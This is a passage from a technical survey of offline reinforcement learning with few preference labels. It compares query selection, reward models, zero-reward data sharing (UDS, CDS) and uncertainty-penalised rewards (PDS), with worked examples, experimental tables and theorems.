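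2. Draw many pairs of segments from the log, and let each network predict which segment a person would prefer.
3. Show a person the pair on which the networks disagree most. If a fraction $p$ of them favour one segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when all seven agree and about 0.245 when they split four to three.
4. Add the answer to the labels, retrain, and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, relabel the whole log and run an offline algorithm on it.

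For the last step, Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression, which, like IQL, imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. A scripted teacher supplied 10 labels for a small maze, 15 for a medium one, and 200 for a running robot whose log came from a random policy. They concentrated on five tasks in which training with a constant reward did clearly worse than training with the true one. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100.

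| Task | Randomly chosen pairs | Pairs chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Running robot, random log | 96.1 | 113.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79.6 | 105.0 |

Ten or fifteen comparisons thus recovered most of the true-reward performance in the mazes. The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement is weaker. Each score is a mean over only three runs, and the gap in the medium maze almost disappears (91.4 against 90.6) with an average that gives less weight to extreme runs. When Shin and colleagues trained the policy with CQL instead, random pairs did better in both mazes (87.0 against 54.8 in the small one). In the OPRIDE experiments, Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on seven Meta-World tasks. Disagreement did better on three and random choice on four. They argue that disagreement can use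 up queries on parts of the log that are irrelevant to the best policy.

OPRL also worked with human answers. Six people each compared 100 pairs from the medium maze. When the reward model was trained on 15 of one person's answers, the policy scored about 120 on average with randomly chosen pairs and 117 with pairs chosen by disagreement, compared with 134.6 using the true reward.

Training on relabelled data can also produce behaviour that is rare or absent in the log. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole hinged to it, each 200 steps long. The pole stayed balanced and the cart in view for 23 steps on average. A policy trained on preferences for balancing raised the average to 111. In another test, the log contained trajectories of an agent travelling between random points in an open maze, and one of the researchers preferred clips in which it moved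 anticlockwise. The resulting policy circled the maze continuously, although the recordings contained only parts of a circuit.

Ten preference labels give weaker results on harder tasks. Yang and colleagues found that, with this many labels, OPRL averaged 30.4 over ten Meta-World tasks and 27.1 on AntMaze, where it scored zero in both medium-sized mazes. On one pushing task it scored 10.6, compared with 57.5 when every reward was set to zero.

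### Changing the reward model, or doing without it

A label covers a whole segment, so the reward model has to infer which steps were responsible for it. This is known as credit assignment. *Preference Transformer* addresses it by using a transformer, which takes a sequence of steps as input, so the reward for a step can depend on what happened before it. For example, closing a jar might earn a reward only if the robot has filled it first. The usual network takes one step at a time as input, so it would need the state to record whether the jar is full.

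With ten labels, Preference Transformer scored 31.4 on Meta-World, about the same as OPRL, and 50.4 on AntMaze, nearly twice OPRL's score. Yang and colleagues say they used the Preference Transformer architecture to make the comparison fair, so the AntMaze gap may be due more to the choice of pairs than to the network.

In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assign rewards directly from the preferences instead of learning a reward model. They give +1 to every step of a preferred segment and −1 to every step of a rejected one, then pass the result to an offline algorithm. They prove that these rewards fit the preferences best if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no step appears twice in the data. The loss falls as the preferred segment's total reward rises relative to the rejected segment's, so when no steps are shared, it is lowest with every preferred step at 1 and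 every rejected step at −1, which gives totals of 20 and −20 for 20-step segments.

These binary labels are crude because every step in a preferred segment gets +1, even if fifteen steps are clumsy and only five are good. Even so, on nine D4RL datasets with simulated preferences, they led to an average score of 65.2, compared with 56.2 for a fitted reward model and 85.0 for the true reward. They did better than the fitted reward model on seven of the nine datasets.

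All three policies in that comparison learned only from the compared segments. Binary labelling assigns no rewards to the rest of the log, and ten comparisons of 50-step segments cover at most 1,000 steps out of perhaps a million. This method is an option when labels are plentiful, but it can't replace relabelling the whole dataset. The proof also points to a weakness of reward models trained on few labels. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the rewards of the compared steps are extreme, and it has no term for the remaining steps, so their rewards depend entirely on how the network generalises.

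### How a reward error spreads

Suppose the reward model is too high by $\varepsilon$ at every step of some behaviour. The estimated value of that behaviour is then too high by

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.05 at every step adds up to an error of 5 in the discounted return. A misjudged step that the robot passes through once adds at most 0.05. The error reaches the full 5 when the robot can stay in the misjudged situation or keep returning to it.

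Now let the robot choose between a path that the labelled segments cover well and a loop that appears in the log but in no labelled segment:

| | True reward per step | Predicted reward per step | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Loop | 0.2 | 1.1 | 20 | 110 |

The learner compares 110 with 100, chooses the loop and earns 20. A prediction of 0.9 for the loop would still have been badly wrong, but the learner would have taken the path and lost nothing. The damage from an error depends on whether it changes which behaviour scores highest.

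The pessimism in IQL and CQL does not help here, because it guards against actions missing from the log, and the loop is in the log. More recordings of the loop would teach the robot to follow it more reliably without correcting the false reward.

### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

Overestimates and underestimates of reward don't cancel out, because the policy follows the highest prediction. The maximum in Q-learning picks out inflated values for the same reason.

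In a simple example, one behaviour is truly worth 60 and the model predicts this correctly, while 100 others are truly worth 50 and their predictions have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of those 100 predictions will be about 75 on average, so the learner will nearly always choose one of these behaviours, which is worth only 50. With ten such behaviours, the highest prediction would average about 65. In this example, adding varied recordings without adding labels makes the overestimate worse, because there are more chances for a large error. Real errors are less independent, since similar behaviours get similar predictions, so the effect grows more slowly. Extra recordings may also contain a truly better behaviour.

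If the reward model overestimates any poor behaviour, the policy may learn it, and most logs contain a lot of poor behaviour. An underestimate matters only if the underestimated behaviour is better than the one chosen.

This selection of errors produces reward overoptimisation, which appeared early on real robots. Cabi and colleagues report that their first policies often exploited "delusions", meaning bad behaviour to which the network gave high rewards. They fixed these by sketching rewards for some of the episodes in which the delusion appeared, retraining the reward model and then the policy, and repeating the cycle two or three times. This remedy requires running the robot between rounds to find out what the policy exploits, which isn't possible when learning from a fixed log.

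In the banana-lifting experiment, Luu and colleagues plotted the rewards that the labels-only model gave to one successful and one failed attempt. The rewards for the successful attempt looked reasonable, but the model also gave high rewards to the second half of the failed one. Training on these rewards could lead a policy to copy the failed attempt.

Tests of the reward model can miss such errors. In the traffic task, the model trained on disagreement pairs ranked 88% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 84% for the model trained on random pairs, but it led to a worse policy (89.0 against 110.1). With three runs, the difference between the policies could be due to chance. But accuracy on random pairs is an average over the log, while a policy's return depends on the few states the policy reaches.

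The offline algorithm affects how much damage errors in the learned reward do. Konyushkova and colleagues trained policies on the same learned reward with two algorithms. Critic-regularised regression (CRR), which imitates recorded actions and uses the estimated values only as weights, performed nearly as well as it did with the true reward. D4PG, which shifts the policy towards whatever action has the highest estimated value, failed completely, although it had reached reasonable scores on two of the four tasks with the true reward. Their intuition is that imitation keeps the policy close to the data. IQL imitates in a similar way, so it should also tolerate some reward errors, but it can still copy a recorded loop.

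### How many labels are enough

Relabelling works well when the reward model is trained on many labels. Luu and colleagues trained the labels-only method on scripted labels for 10,000 pairs on D4RL and 50,000 on Meta-World. It averaged 92.4 on D4RL, compared with 93.6 for the true reward, and about 73 on Meta-World, compared with 71.0 for the true reward. With ten labels, it averaged 65.3 on D4RL and 31.0 on Meta-World. The break-even points mentioned earlier, roughly 50 to 100 labels on D4RL and about 1,000 on Meta-World, fall between these small and large label counts.

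Scores vary widely across the datasets behind the D4RL average. For a two-legged walking robot with a medium-expert log, ten labels gave 103.4, close to the 109.9 obtained with the true reward. Half of that log is expert behaviour, so even a poor reward model leaves the policy with good actions to imitate. With the medium-replay log for the same robot, ten labels gave 32.4, with a standard deviation of 27.1 over five runs, compared with 72.6 for the true reward. A reward model learned from ten labels on such a log may be usable in one run and worthless in the next.

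A person can make the 1,000 comparisons for a Meta-World task in an hour or so, and 2,000 in under three hours. For one such task, collecting more comparisons is a serious alternative to designing an algorithm that needs fewer. Learning from only ten labels is more useful when every new task or user needs a separate reward, or when judging the clips requires a scarce expert.

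## Giving unlabelled data a constant reward and sharing it selectively

Training a policy on a learned reward favours actions whose reward is overestimated, so one option is not to predict rewards for unlabelled data. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the known rewards and give every other transition the lowest reward the task allows. They call this unlabelled data sharing (UDS). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the task is to open a door, every unlabelled step gets 0, even the one where the robot opens the door.

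UDS needs a true reward for each step in part of the log. Preference labels don't supply these, so experiments with UDS are only indirect evidence about learning from preferences. Konyushkova and colleagues also gave unlabelled steps a 0, but mostly as a target for training a reward model, whereas in UDS the policy learns from the 0 directly.

### What a zero does to a transition

A transition with a reward of 0 can still be valuable, because its value includes later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unlabelled step that leads into a state worth 100 is worth 99, and a state ten unlabelled steps further back is worth about 90. A robot can therefore use recordings of itself wandering through a maze to learn how to reach a goal whose reward appears only in the labelled data.

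The learner loses the reward that the unlabelled step itself should have earned. Suppose the log contains 40 recordings of gripping the handle in some state, 10 labelled with a reward of 1 and 30 unlabelled. The learner trains on ten 1s and thirty 0s, which average 0.25. In general, if a fraction $f(s,a)$ of the recordings of a state and action have labels, UDS shrinks the reward from $r$ to $f r$. The error is $(1-f)\,r$, which is never negative as long as the lowest reward is 0.

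### The guarantee, term by term

Write $\mu$ for the mixed behaviour recorded in the combined log and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that UDS learns from it. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; V(\mu) \;-\; \text{reward bias} \;-\; \text{sampling error} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,D(\hat\pi,\mu)}_{\text{policy improvement}}.$$

The *reward bias* is

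$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\mu}(s,a)-d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a),$$

where $d^{\mu}$ and $d^{\hat\pi}$ are the shares of time that the log and the learned policy spend on each state and action. It compares how much reward the zeros have erased from the log's average step with how much they have erased from the policy's average step. If the log's steps lose 0.3 on average and the policy's lose 0.1, the bias is $0.2/0.01 = 20$. The zeros have then driven the policy away from good behaviour that happened to lack labels. If the policy's steps lose more than the log's, the bias is negative and improves the guarantee, because the policy is truly earning more than the learner gives it credit for.

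The *sampling error* comes from having seen each state only a limited number of times. It is of the order of

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat\pi}\left[\sqrt{\frac{D(\hat\pi,\mu)(s)}{n(s)}}\,\right],$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of recordings of state $s$ and $D$ measures how far the policy departs from the log in that state. If the policy always takes one action, and $m$ of the $n$ recordings show that action, the fraction under the root works out as $1/m - 1/n$. With 5 out of 10 recordings, its root is 0.32. Ten more recordings of other actions make it slightly worse, at 0.39. A further 990 recordings, of which 99 show the right action, would instead have reduced it from 0.32 to 0.09. So a large unlabelled log helps when it contains the actions that the policy wants to take, even if only occasionally.

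The *policy improvement* term reflects the offline algorithm's objective, which is to maximise the estimated return minus a penalty of $\alpha$ times the departure from the log. Copying the log incurs no penalty, so the algorithm departs from it only when the estimated gain at least equals the penalty.

The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, all of which appear in the log. It also compares the policy with $\mu$, the average behaviour in the *combined* log, rather than with a policy trained on the labelled part alone. Adding many poor trajectories to a few good ones lowers $V(\mu)$, so the guarantee can hold even when the added data makes the policy worse.

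### When wrong zeros are cheap

Yu and colleagues pick out three situations in which they expect the extra data to outweigh the wrong rewards.

In the simplest case, the labelled part of the log is a random sample of the whole, so the labelled fraction $f$ is the same everywhere. If 1% of all recordings have labels, UDS multiplies every reward by 0.01, which doesn't change which policy is best. The reward bias reduces to the log's return minus the policy's, multiplied by $(1-f)$, so it is negative whenever the policy improves on the log.

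Zero rewards can also do little harm when the labelled and unlabelled data differ greatly in quality. If the labelled data come from an expert and the unlabelled data from clumsy attempts, the true rewards of those attempts are close to 0. If the labelled data are poor and the unlabelled data excellent, the zeros are badly wrong, but the good recordings raise $V(\mu)$, and an algorithm that stays close to the logged data will copy them to some extent regardless of their rewards.

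The last situation is a long task with a lot of unlabelled data. The effective length of the task is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The sampling error grows as $H^2$ and the reward bias only as $H$. If unlabelled data multiply the number of recordings of each state by about $H^2$, the sampling error falls by a factor of $H$, and both errors then grow at the same rate. This condition is demanding, because with $\gamma = 0.99$, $H$ is 100 and the learner would need 10,000 times as many recordings of each state. A hundredfold increase, as in most of Yu and colleagues' hopper experiments, divides the sampling error by ten if the policy's departure from the log stays the same.

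### Errors that all point the same way

UDS can do better than a learned reward because of the sign of the errors, even though a learned reward is often closer to the truth than a constant 0. For any method of filling in rewards, the reward bias has the form given above, with $(1-f)\,r$ replaced by $r - \hat r$, the true reward minus the one the learner uses.

When the learned policy takes a step more often than it appears in the log, $d^{\mu}-d^{\hat\pi}$ is negative. Under UDS, $r-\hat r$ is zero or positive, so the product of the two differences is zero or negative and the step cannot add to the bias. Under a reward model, the policy tends to favour steps whose rewards the model overestimates. For these steps $r-\hat r$ is also negative, so the product is positive and the bias grows.

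Under UDS, the robot that left a well-labelled path for an overrated loop would have stayed on the path, because every step of the loop would get a reward of 0. If the loop had really been worth 1.5 per step, against 1 for the path, the robot would still have stayed on the path under UDS, and its total value would have been 50 lower than if it had used an accurate reward model and taken the loop.

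So the sign of the errors favours UDS, but its errors may be larger than a reward predictor's. UDS gives every successful step in the unlabelled data a reward of 0, and a decent predictor is unlikely to make an error that large.

### Admitting only part of the data

Adding data with correct rewards can still make a policy worse. *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a simulated two-legged robot, with 5,000 expert transitions for jumping and about 141,000 mediocre ones for running forwards and backwards. The researchers could calculate the true jumping reward for any transition, so they gave the running data correct jumping rewards and trained on all the data. The return for jumping fell from 1,575 to 885. When all three tasks started with data from half-trained policies, the same procedure raised the average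 return from 285 to 748.

Offline algorithms limit how far a policy can move from the log. Once most of the log shows running, a policy that jumps well is far from it, and the algorithm pulls the policy back towards running. The remedy is conservative data sharing (CDS), which works as follows:

1. Train a conservative value function for the task, for example with CQL.
2. Calculate its values for all the transitions that belong to the task, and find a chosen percentile.
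3. Admit a transition from elsewhere only if its value is at least that high.
4. Improve the policy on the enlarged dataset, update the value function and repeat.

If the task's own transitions have values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and the threshold is the median, CDS admits an outside transition worth 7 and leaves out one worth 5. In symbols, it admits $(s,a)$ if

$$\Delta(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - P_{k\%}\big\{\hat Q(s',a') : (s',a')\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{labelled}}\big\} \ge 0.$$

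An earlier version added only transitions that brought the logged data closer to the policy. This was too cautious, because data that widen the gap can still help by covering more states.

The original CDS needs the true reward of every transition it considers. In later work, Yu and colleagues dropped this requirement by combining CDS with UDS. Unlabelled transitions get a reward of 0, and CDS sets their weight. A transition with a reward of 0 can still pass the test if it leads to a valuable state. They replace the sharp cut-off with an S-shaped function of $\Delta$, which gives half weight to a transition exactly at the threshold. They set the threshold at the 50th percentile in most experiments and at the 90th in Meta-World.

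The justification for the combination is a pair of theorems about the ideal mix of data. To minimise the reward bias alone, the share of each state and action in the training data should be proportional to

$$\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^{\pi}(s,a)},$$

where $d_L$ is its share of the labelled data and $d^{\pi}$ is how often the policy visits it. A step that makes up 40% of the labelled data and 10% of the policy's visits gets the same weight as one with the percentages swapped. A step that the policy visits constantly but that never appears with a label gets no weight at all, because its reward is pure guesswork.

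That would throw away most of what an unlabelled log has to offer. The other theorem therefore includes the sampling error and chooses the shares $p(s,a)$ that minimise

$$\sum_{s,a}\left[\,C_1\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sqrt{p(s,a)}} + C_2\,d_L(s,a)\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{p(s,a)}\right].$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the sizes of the two datasets. As $p$ approaches 0 for any step the policy visits, the first term grows without limit, so the ideal mix must include every such step, labelled or not. Calculating the ideal mix exactly requires $d^{\pi}$, which is hard to estimate from a log. CDS is used as an approximation because it also favours data similar to what the policy does. The theorems make the combination plausible but do not prove that CDS finds the ideal mix.

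### Seven mixtures of hopper data

To see when UDS works, Yu and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot on 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones, with both parts drawn from random, half-trained ("medium") or expert behaviour. The normalised scores are averages over ten runs with CQL:

| Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled data only | UDS | UDS with CDS | All data with true rewards |
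|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The last column helps to separate the effect of wrong rewards from the effect of extra data. UDS lowered the score from 77.1 to 64.8 when it added medium data to labelled expert data, although Yu and colleagues write that it helps in this case. The zero rewards did not cause the drop, because true rewards gave 64.6. The more likely cause is the large amount of mediocre behaviour in the added data, as with the jumping robot. Filtering the data brought the score back up to 78.1.

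With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, however, UDS cut the score from 28.7 to 9.9, while using the true rewards raised it to 38.9. The wrong rewards therefore lowered the score by 29 points, and selective sharing recovered most of that loss, reaching 33.2. Yu and colleagues suggest that the medium data already covered enough states, so the random data added little except bias.

The largest gain came from adding expert recordings to random labelled data, which raised the score from 9.6 to 95.9 even though every expert recording had a reward of 0. About 99% of the combined data was expert behaviour, and CQL keeps the policy close to the behaviour in its data, so the policy could do well with little help from the rewards. A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. With only 10,000 expert transitions, the same number as the labelled random ones, UDS scored 10.0, compared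 with 71.9 for true rewards. UDS scored 81.8 with 100,000 expert transitions and 97.0 with a million. When expert behaviour doesn't dominate the data, CQL needs the rewards to distinguish good behaviour from bad, and setting the expert rewards to 0 removes that information.

Selective sharing improved on plain UDS in six of the seven mixtures, but it also did poorly in the case with equal amounts of data (10.1). The filter relies on values that the learner computes from the same zero rewards. If a good trajectory doesn't lead to states with known rewards, the value function is unlikely to assign it a high value.

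### Constant labels against learned rewards

Yu and colleagues also compared UDS with a reward predictor, trained on the labelled transitions and then used to relabel the rest. Both used CQL. The AntMaze tests had 10,000 labelled expert transitions. In the Meta-World tests, the unlabelled data for each task came from the other three. All figures are success rates in per cent:

| Task | Labelled data only | Reward predictor | UDS | UDS with CDS |
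|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium-play | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| AntMaze, large-play | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 47.1 |
| Open a door | 14.5 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| Close a door | 4.0 | 99.3 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| Open a drawer | 16.0 | 13.3 | 61.8 | 73.5 |
| Close a drawer | 99.0 | 50.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

In the medium maze, UDS scored within half a point of a policy trained with true rewards on all the data (83.1). The reward predictor scored 0.0, as did two other methods that learn to recognise success from examples. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictors could not generalise from so few labelled transitions. The zero rewards that UDS assigned were probably nearly all correct, since in a multi-task version of AntMaze with several goals, only 4.3% of the transitions borrowed from other goals counted as successes in the medium maze, and 1.6% in the large one.

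The result reverses on the door-closing task. The other three tasks begin with the door already closed, so 99.2% of the borrowed data counts as success and nearly every zero reward is wrong. A predictor that gives high rewards to almost all of this data would usually be right. Successes also make up 91.6% of the borrowed data for the drawer-closing task, but the wrong zeros did no harm there. The robot had 152,000 labelled transitions for closing the drawer, enough to succeed 99% of the time without borrowed data, and only 2,000 for closing the door.

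About 60% of the borrowed data counted as success, averaged over the four Meta-World tasks. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that UDS works even when most of its rewards are wrong. However, the two closing tasks account for most of that average, and the rates on the other two were 47.4% and 0.1%.

They tested this more directly by filtering the borrowed data to contain 5%, 50% or 90% successes. UDS succeeded in 21.4%, 54.3% and 57.4% of trials on average, respectively, so it did better when more of its rewards were wrong. The robot can learn what to do from recordings of success, and this seems to matter more than the missing reward. However, filtering also changes how much data remains, and the success rate for door-closing stayed at 0% throughout.

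These results vary widely between runs. The 95% interval for UDS on door-opening was 51.9% plus or minus 25.3 points. UDS scored 0.0% in a separate test of the same task, apparently with the same 152,000 labelled transitions. In that test, it gained only when the labelled set was small.

On ten simulated pick-and-place tasks with camera images, UDS raised the average success rate from 60.8% to 67.3%, and selective sharing raised it to 75.0%. Both methods did about as well as they did with true rewards. The comparison did not include a reward predictor.

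*The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with IQL instead of CQL, and the reward predictor usually did better. On the same four Meta-World tasks, it averaged 105.5 on the paper's scale, compared with 57.2 for UDS and 52.4 for labelled data alone. It also scored 8 to 33 points higher in all four of the paper's AntMaze settings.

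Their results for the hopping robot differ even more from the earlier ones. With 50,000 random labelled transitions and 100,000 expert unlabelled ones, UDS scored 4.3 and the predictor 84.7. When the labelled data was expert and the unlabelled data random, UDS scored 53.3 and the predictor 27.9. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is better to predict rewards when the unlabelled data is good and to assign zeros when it is poor.

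The switch to IQL may explain part of the gap between 95.9 and 4.3, but the proportions of data also differ. Yu and colleagues used 100 expert transitions for each random one, while Hu and colleagues used two for each random one. The follow-up experiment with CQL had already shown UDS collapsing at a ratio of one to one. Hu and colleagues' results are also puzzling because true rewards scored only 40.1 in that test, less than half the predictor's score, so it is risky to attribute the differences entirely to reward error.

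The two sets of experiments support constant labels mainly where the unlabelled data is poor, or where it contains so much good behaviour that the algorithm will copy it anyway. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, call UDS surprisingly effective, but their own method fits a cautious reward model to the labels and uses it to fill in the missing rewards.

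### Choosing the constant when only preferences are known

With preferences, the learner has no true rewards to keep, so a version of UDS would use a reward model's predictions inside the compared segments and a constant everywhere else. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tried this, so what follows is an inference from the Bradley–Terry model, not an experimental result.

The difficulty is that the zero point of a fitted reward is arbitrary. Suppose the model gives good steps 0.5 and poor steps −1.5. Adding 10 to both fits the answers equally well, but it completely changes what a 0 means:

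| | Original fit | Same fit plus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Good labelled step | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Poor labelled step | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| Unlabelled step, given 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlabelled step, given the lowest fitted reward | −1.5 | 8.5 |

In the original fit, a reward of 0 places unlabelled steps well above poor labelled ones, so it no longer errs on the low side and the argument for UDS no longer holds. After adding 10 to the fitted rewards, the same 0 is 8.5 below the worst labelled step, and the policy will strongly avoid unlabelled steps. Using the lowest fitted reward instead avoids this problem because it shifts with the others. The two columns then differ by 10 in every row that matters, which is harmless if all episodes are the same length.

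The "lowest" reward could be defined as the minimum over the compared steps or over the whole log. The minimum over the compared steps may be higher than the true reward of some terrible behaviour that nobody has judged. The minimum over the whole log is safer in that respect, but it depends on the network's most extreme prediction among perhaps a million. The closest precedent is an experiment with the two-legged robot, in which Yu and colleagues used the lowest reward observed in the target task's own data. UDS averaged 797 in that experiment, less than the 927 from labelled data alone, mainly because jumping got worse again. Selective sharing raised the average to 1,029.

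A few labels also don't determine the scale of the reward. When the labels are consistent, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the rewards become more extreme, so the lowest fitted reward depends on how long training continues. Limiting rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, would prevent this.

The binary labels of Xu and colleagues already have such a range. Extending them as UDS does would give −1 to the whole unlabelled log, and the learner could no longer distinguish rejected behaviour from behaviour nobody had judged. When the same step appears several times, its labels in effect average out, so a step that appears once in a preferred segment and three times without a label would end up at −0.5.

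With ten comparisons, the shortage of labelled steps is probably a bigger obstacle than the choice of constant. Drawing the pairs at random from the log makes the labelled steps a random sample of it, which is the most favourable case in the theory. But ten comparisons label at most about 0.1% of a million-step log, compared with 1% in the hopper experiments. Most parts of the log would contain no labelled steps and a few would contain dozens, so the fraction $f$ would be far from constant, and the policy would learn to return to whatever the preferred clips happened to show. A fitted reward model would at least estimate rewards for the unlabelled steps.

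Shin and colleagues tested constant rewards alongside preference-learned ones, but they replaced *every* reward in the log with either 0 or the dataset's average reward. This measures how much a benchmark depends on rewards, but not whether known rewards in one part of the log can be combined with a constant in the rest.

Selective sharing should be easier to combine with preferences, though this too is an inference. If the learner labels the whole log with a fitted reward model and uses CDS to select transitions, adding 10 to every reward raises all values by $10/(1-\gamma)$ when episodes never end. The percentile threshold rises by the same amount, so CDS admits the same transitions as before. CDS would still not guard against false rewards, because it selects transitions with high estimated values, and the loop with an inflated prediction has a higher estimated value than the path.

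## Penalising rewards the model is unsure of

UDS gives every unlabelled step the lowest reward, even a step that looks just like one people preferred. A less severe rule subtracts a penalty from the reward model's prediction that grows with the model's uncertainty. This removes much of the predicted reward from unfamiliar steps but little from familiar ones.

CQL lowers the value of unrecorded actions, so it did not correct the overrated loop, which was in the log. A penalty on uncertain rewards can correct it, because no labelled segment showed the loop. If the penalty there is 0.3 per step, the loop's predicted reward falls from 1.1 to 0.8 per step and its value falls from 110 to 80. The path's value is 100, so the robot takes the path.

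A penalty also makes the learner less likely to select overestimated behaviours. In the earlier example, the highest of 100 uncertain predictions averaged about 75 and beat a behaviour correctly valued at 60. Subtracting two standard deviations, or 20 points, from each uncertain prediction lowers the 75 to 55, so the learner chooses correctly. However, if one of the uncertain behaviours really is worth 75, the learner will probably miss it.

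### Provable data sharing

Hu and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called provable data sharing (PDS). It starts from a log in which some transitions have numeric rewards, so preferences play no part in the original version:

1. Fit a reward model to the labelled transitions.
2. Estimate how uncertain its prediction is at every step of the log.
3. Subtract a penalty proportional to that uncertainty, and replace any negative result with 0.
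4. Write these rewards into the log and run an offline algorithm, such as IQL.

The theory assumes a *linear* environment. A known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state and action, and both the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those features. The penalised reward is then

$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\Big\{\phi^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\;0\Big\},\qquad \Lambda=\nu I+\sum_{\text{labelled steps}}\phi\,\phi^\top .$$

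The weights $\hat\theta$ come from a least-squares fit, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. The matrix $\Lambda$ measures how much labelled data there is for each combination of features, and $\nu$ is a small constant that keeps $\Lambda$ invertible.

Suppose one feature measures gripping and the other pushing. The labelled data contains 99 steps of pure gripping, each with a reward of 1, and no pushing. With $\nu=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the formula gives roughly:

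| Step | Features | Predicted reward | Penalty | Reward used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Some of each | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pushing | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A million unlabelled recordings of pushing would leave these penalties unchanged, because $\Lambda$ contains only labelled steps.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ their coverage of the best policy. A *larger* coefficient means better coverage here, the reverse of the density ratio. Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shortfall is at most

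$$\underbrace{\frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}}_{\text{error about the world}}+\underbrace{\frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_0C_0}}}_{\text{error about the reward}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $c$ is a constant and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are logarithmic factors. Unlabelled data appears only in the part about the world. If there are 99 unlabelled transitions for every labelled one and coverage is equal, that part shrinks by a factor of ten. If the unlabelled data covers the best policy only 1/99 as well, it shrinks by a factor of just 1.4. The part about the reward stays the same in both cases.

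The proof covers a more elaborate algorithm than the four steps above. From all the reward functions that fit the labels, it picks the one under which the best achievable value is lowest. This search takes a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues suggest penalising each step separately, which can be more pessimistic than necessary. Suppose the labels fit two reward functions, one that gives 1 for opening the left drawer and 0 for the right, and one that gives the reverse. A trajectory that opens both drawers earns 1 under either function, but the lowest plausible reward for each drawer is 0, so the step-by-step version values the trajectory at 0.

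*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) relaxes the linear assumption by replacing the list of features with a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The uncertainty then depends on how closely a step resembles the labelled ones. With 99 labels at a single point and $\nu=1$, the uncertainty is 0.1 at that point, about 0.87 where the similarity is one half, and 1 far away.

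Their bound limits the shortfall to twice the sum of the reward and value penalties on the steps that the best policy takes. The factor of two arises because the prediction can be too low by as much as the penalty, and subtracting the penalty can make the estimate too low by the same amount again. If the best policy takes 50 steps with a reward penalty of 0.05 each, the reward part of the bound is 2 × 50 × 0.05 = 5. The bound doesn't include penalties on other steps in the log, however large.

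To bound how fast the shortfall shrinks with more data, Lai and colleagues also assume that the log explores every direction of the feature space. For a kernel equivalent to $d$ features and episodes of $H$ steps, the shortfall is then at most of the order of $H\sqrt{d/N_1}+H^{5/2}\sqrt{d/N_2}$, where $N_1$ is the number of labelled trajectories and $N_2$ the number of unlabelled ones. They point out that the assumption can't hold for kernels with infinitely many features, such as the popular squared-exponential kernel. For that kernel, they use a toy experiment instead.

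### PDS with neural networks

With neural networks there is no $\Lambda$, so PDS trains an ensemble of ten reward networks and uses their spread as the measure of uncertainty. The reward is

$$\hat r=\max\Big\{\min_j f_j-k\sigma,\;0\Big\},\qquad k=25\cdot\frac{\max(\bar r_L-\bar r_U,\,0)}{|\bar r_L|+\epsilon},$$

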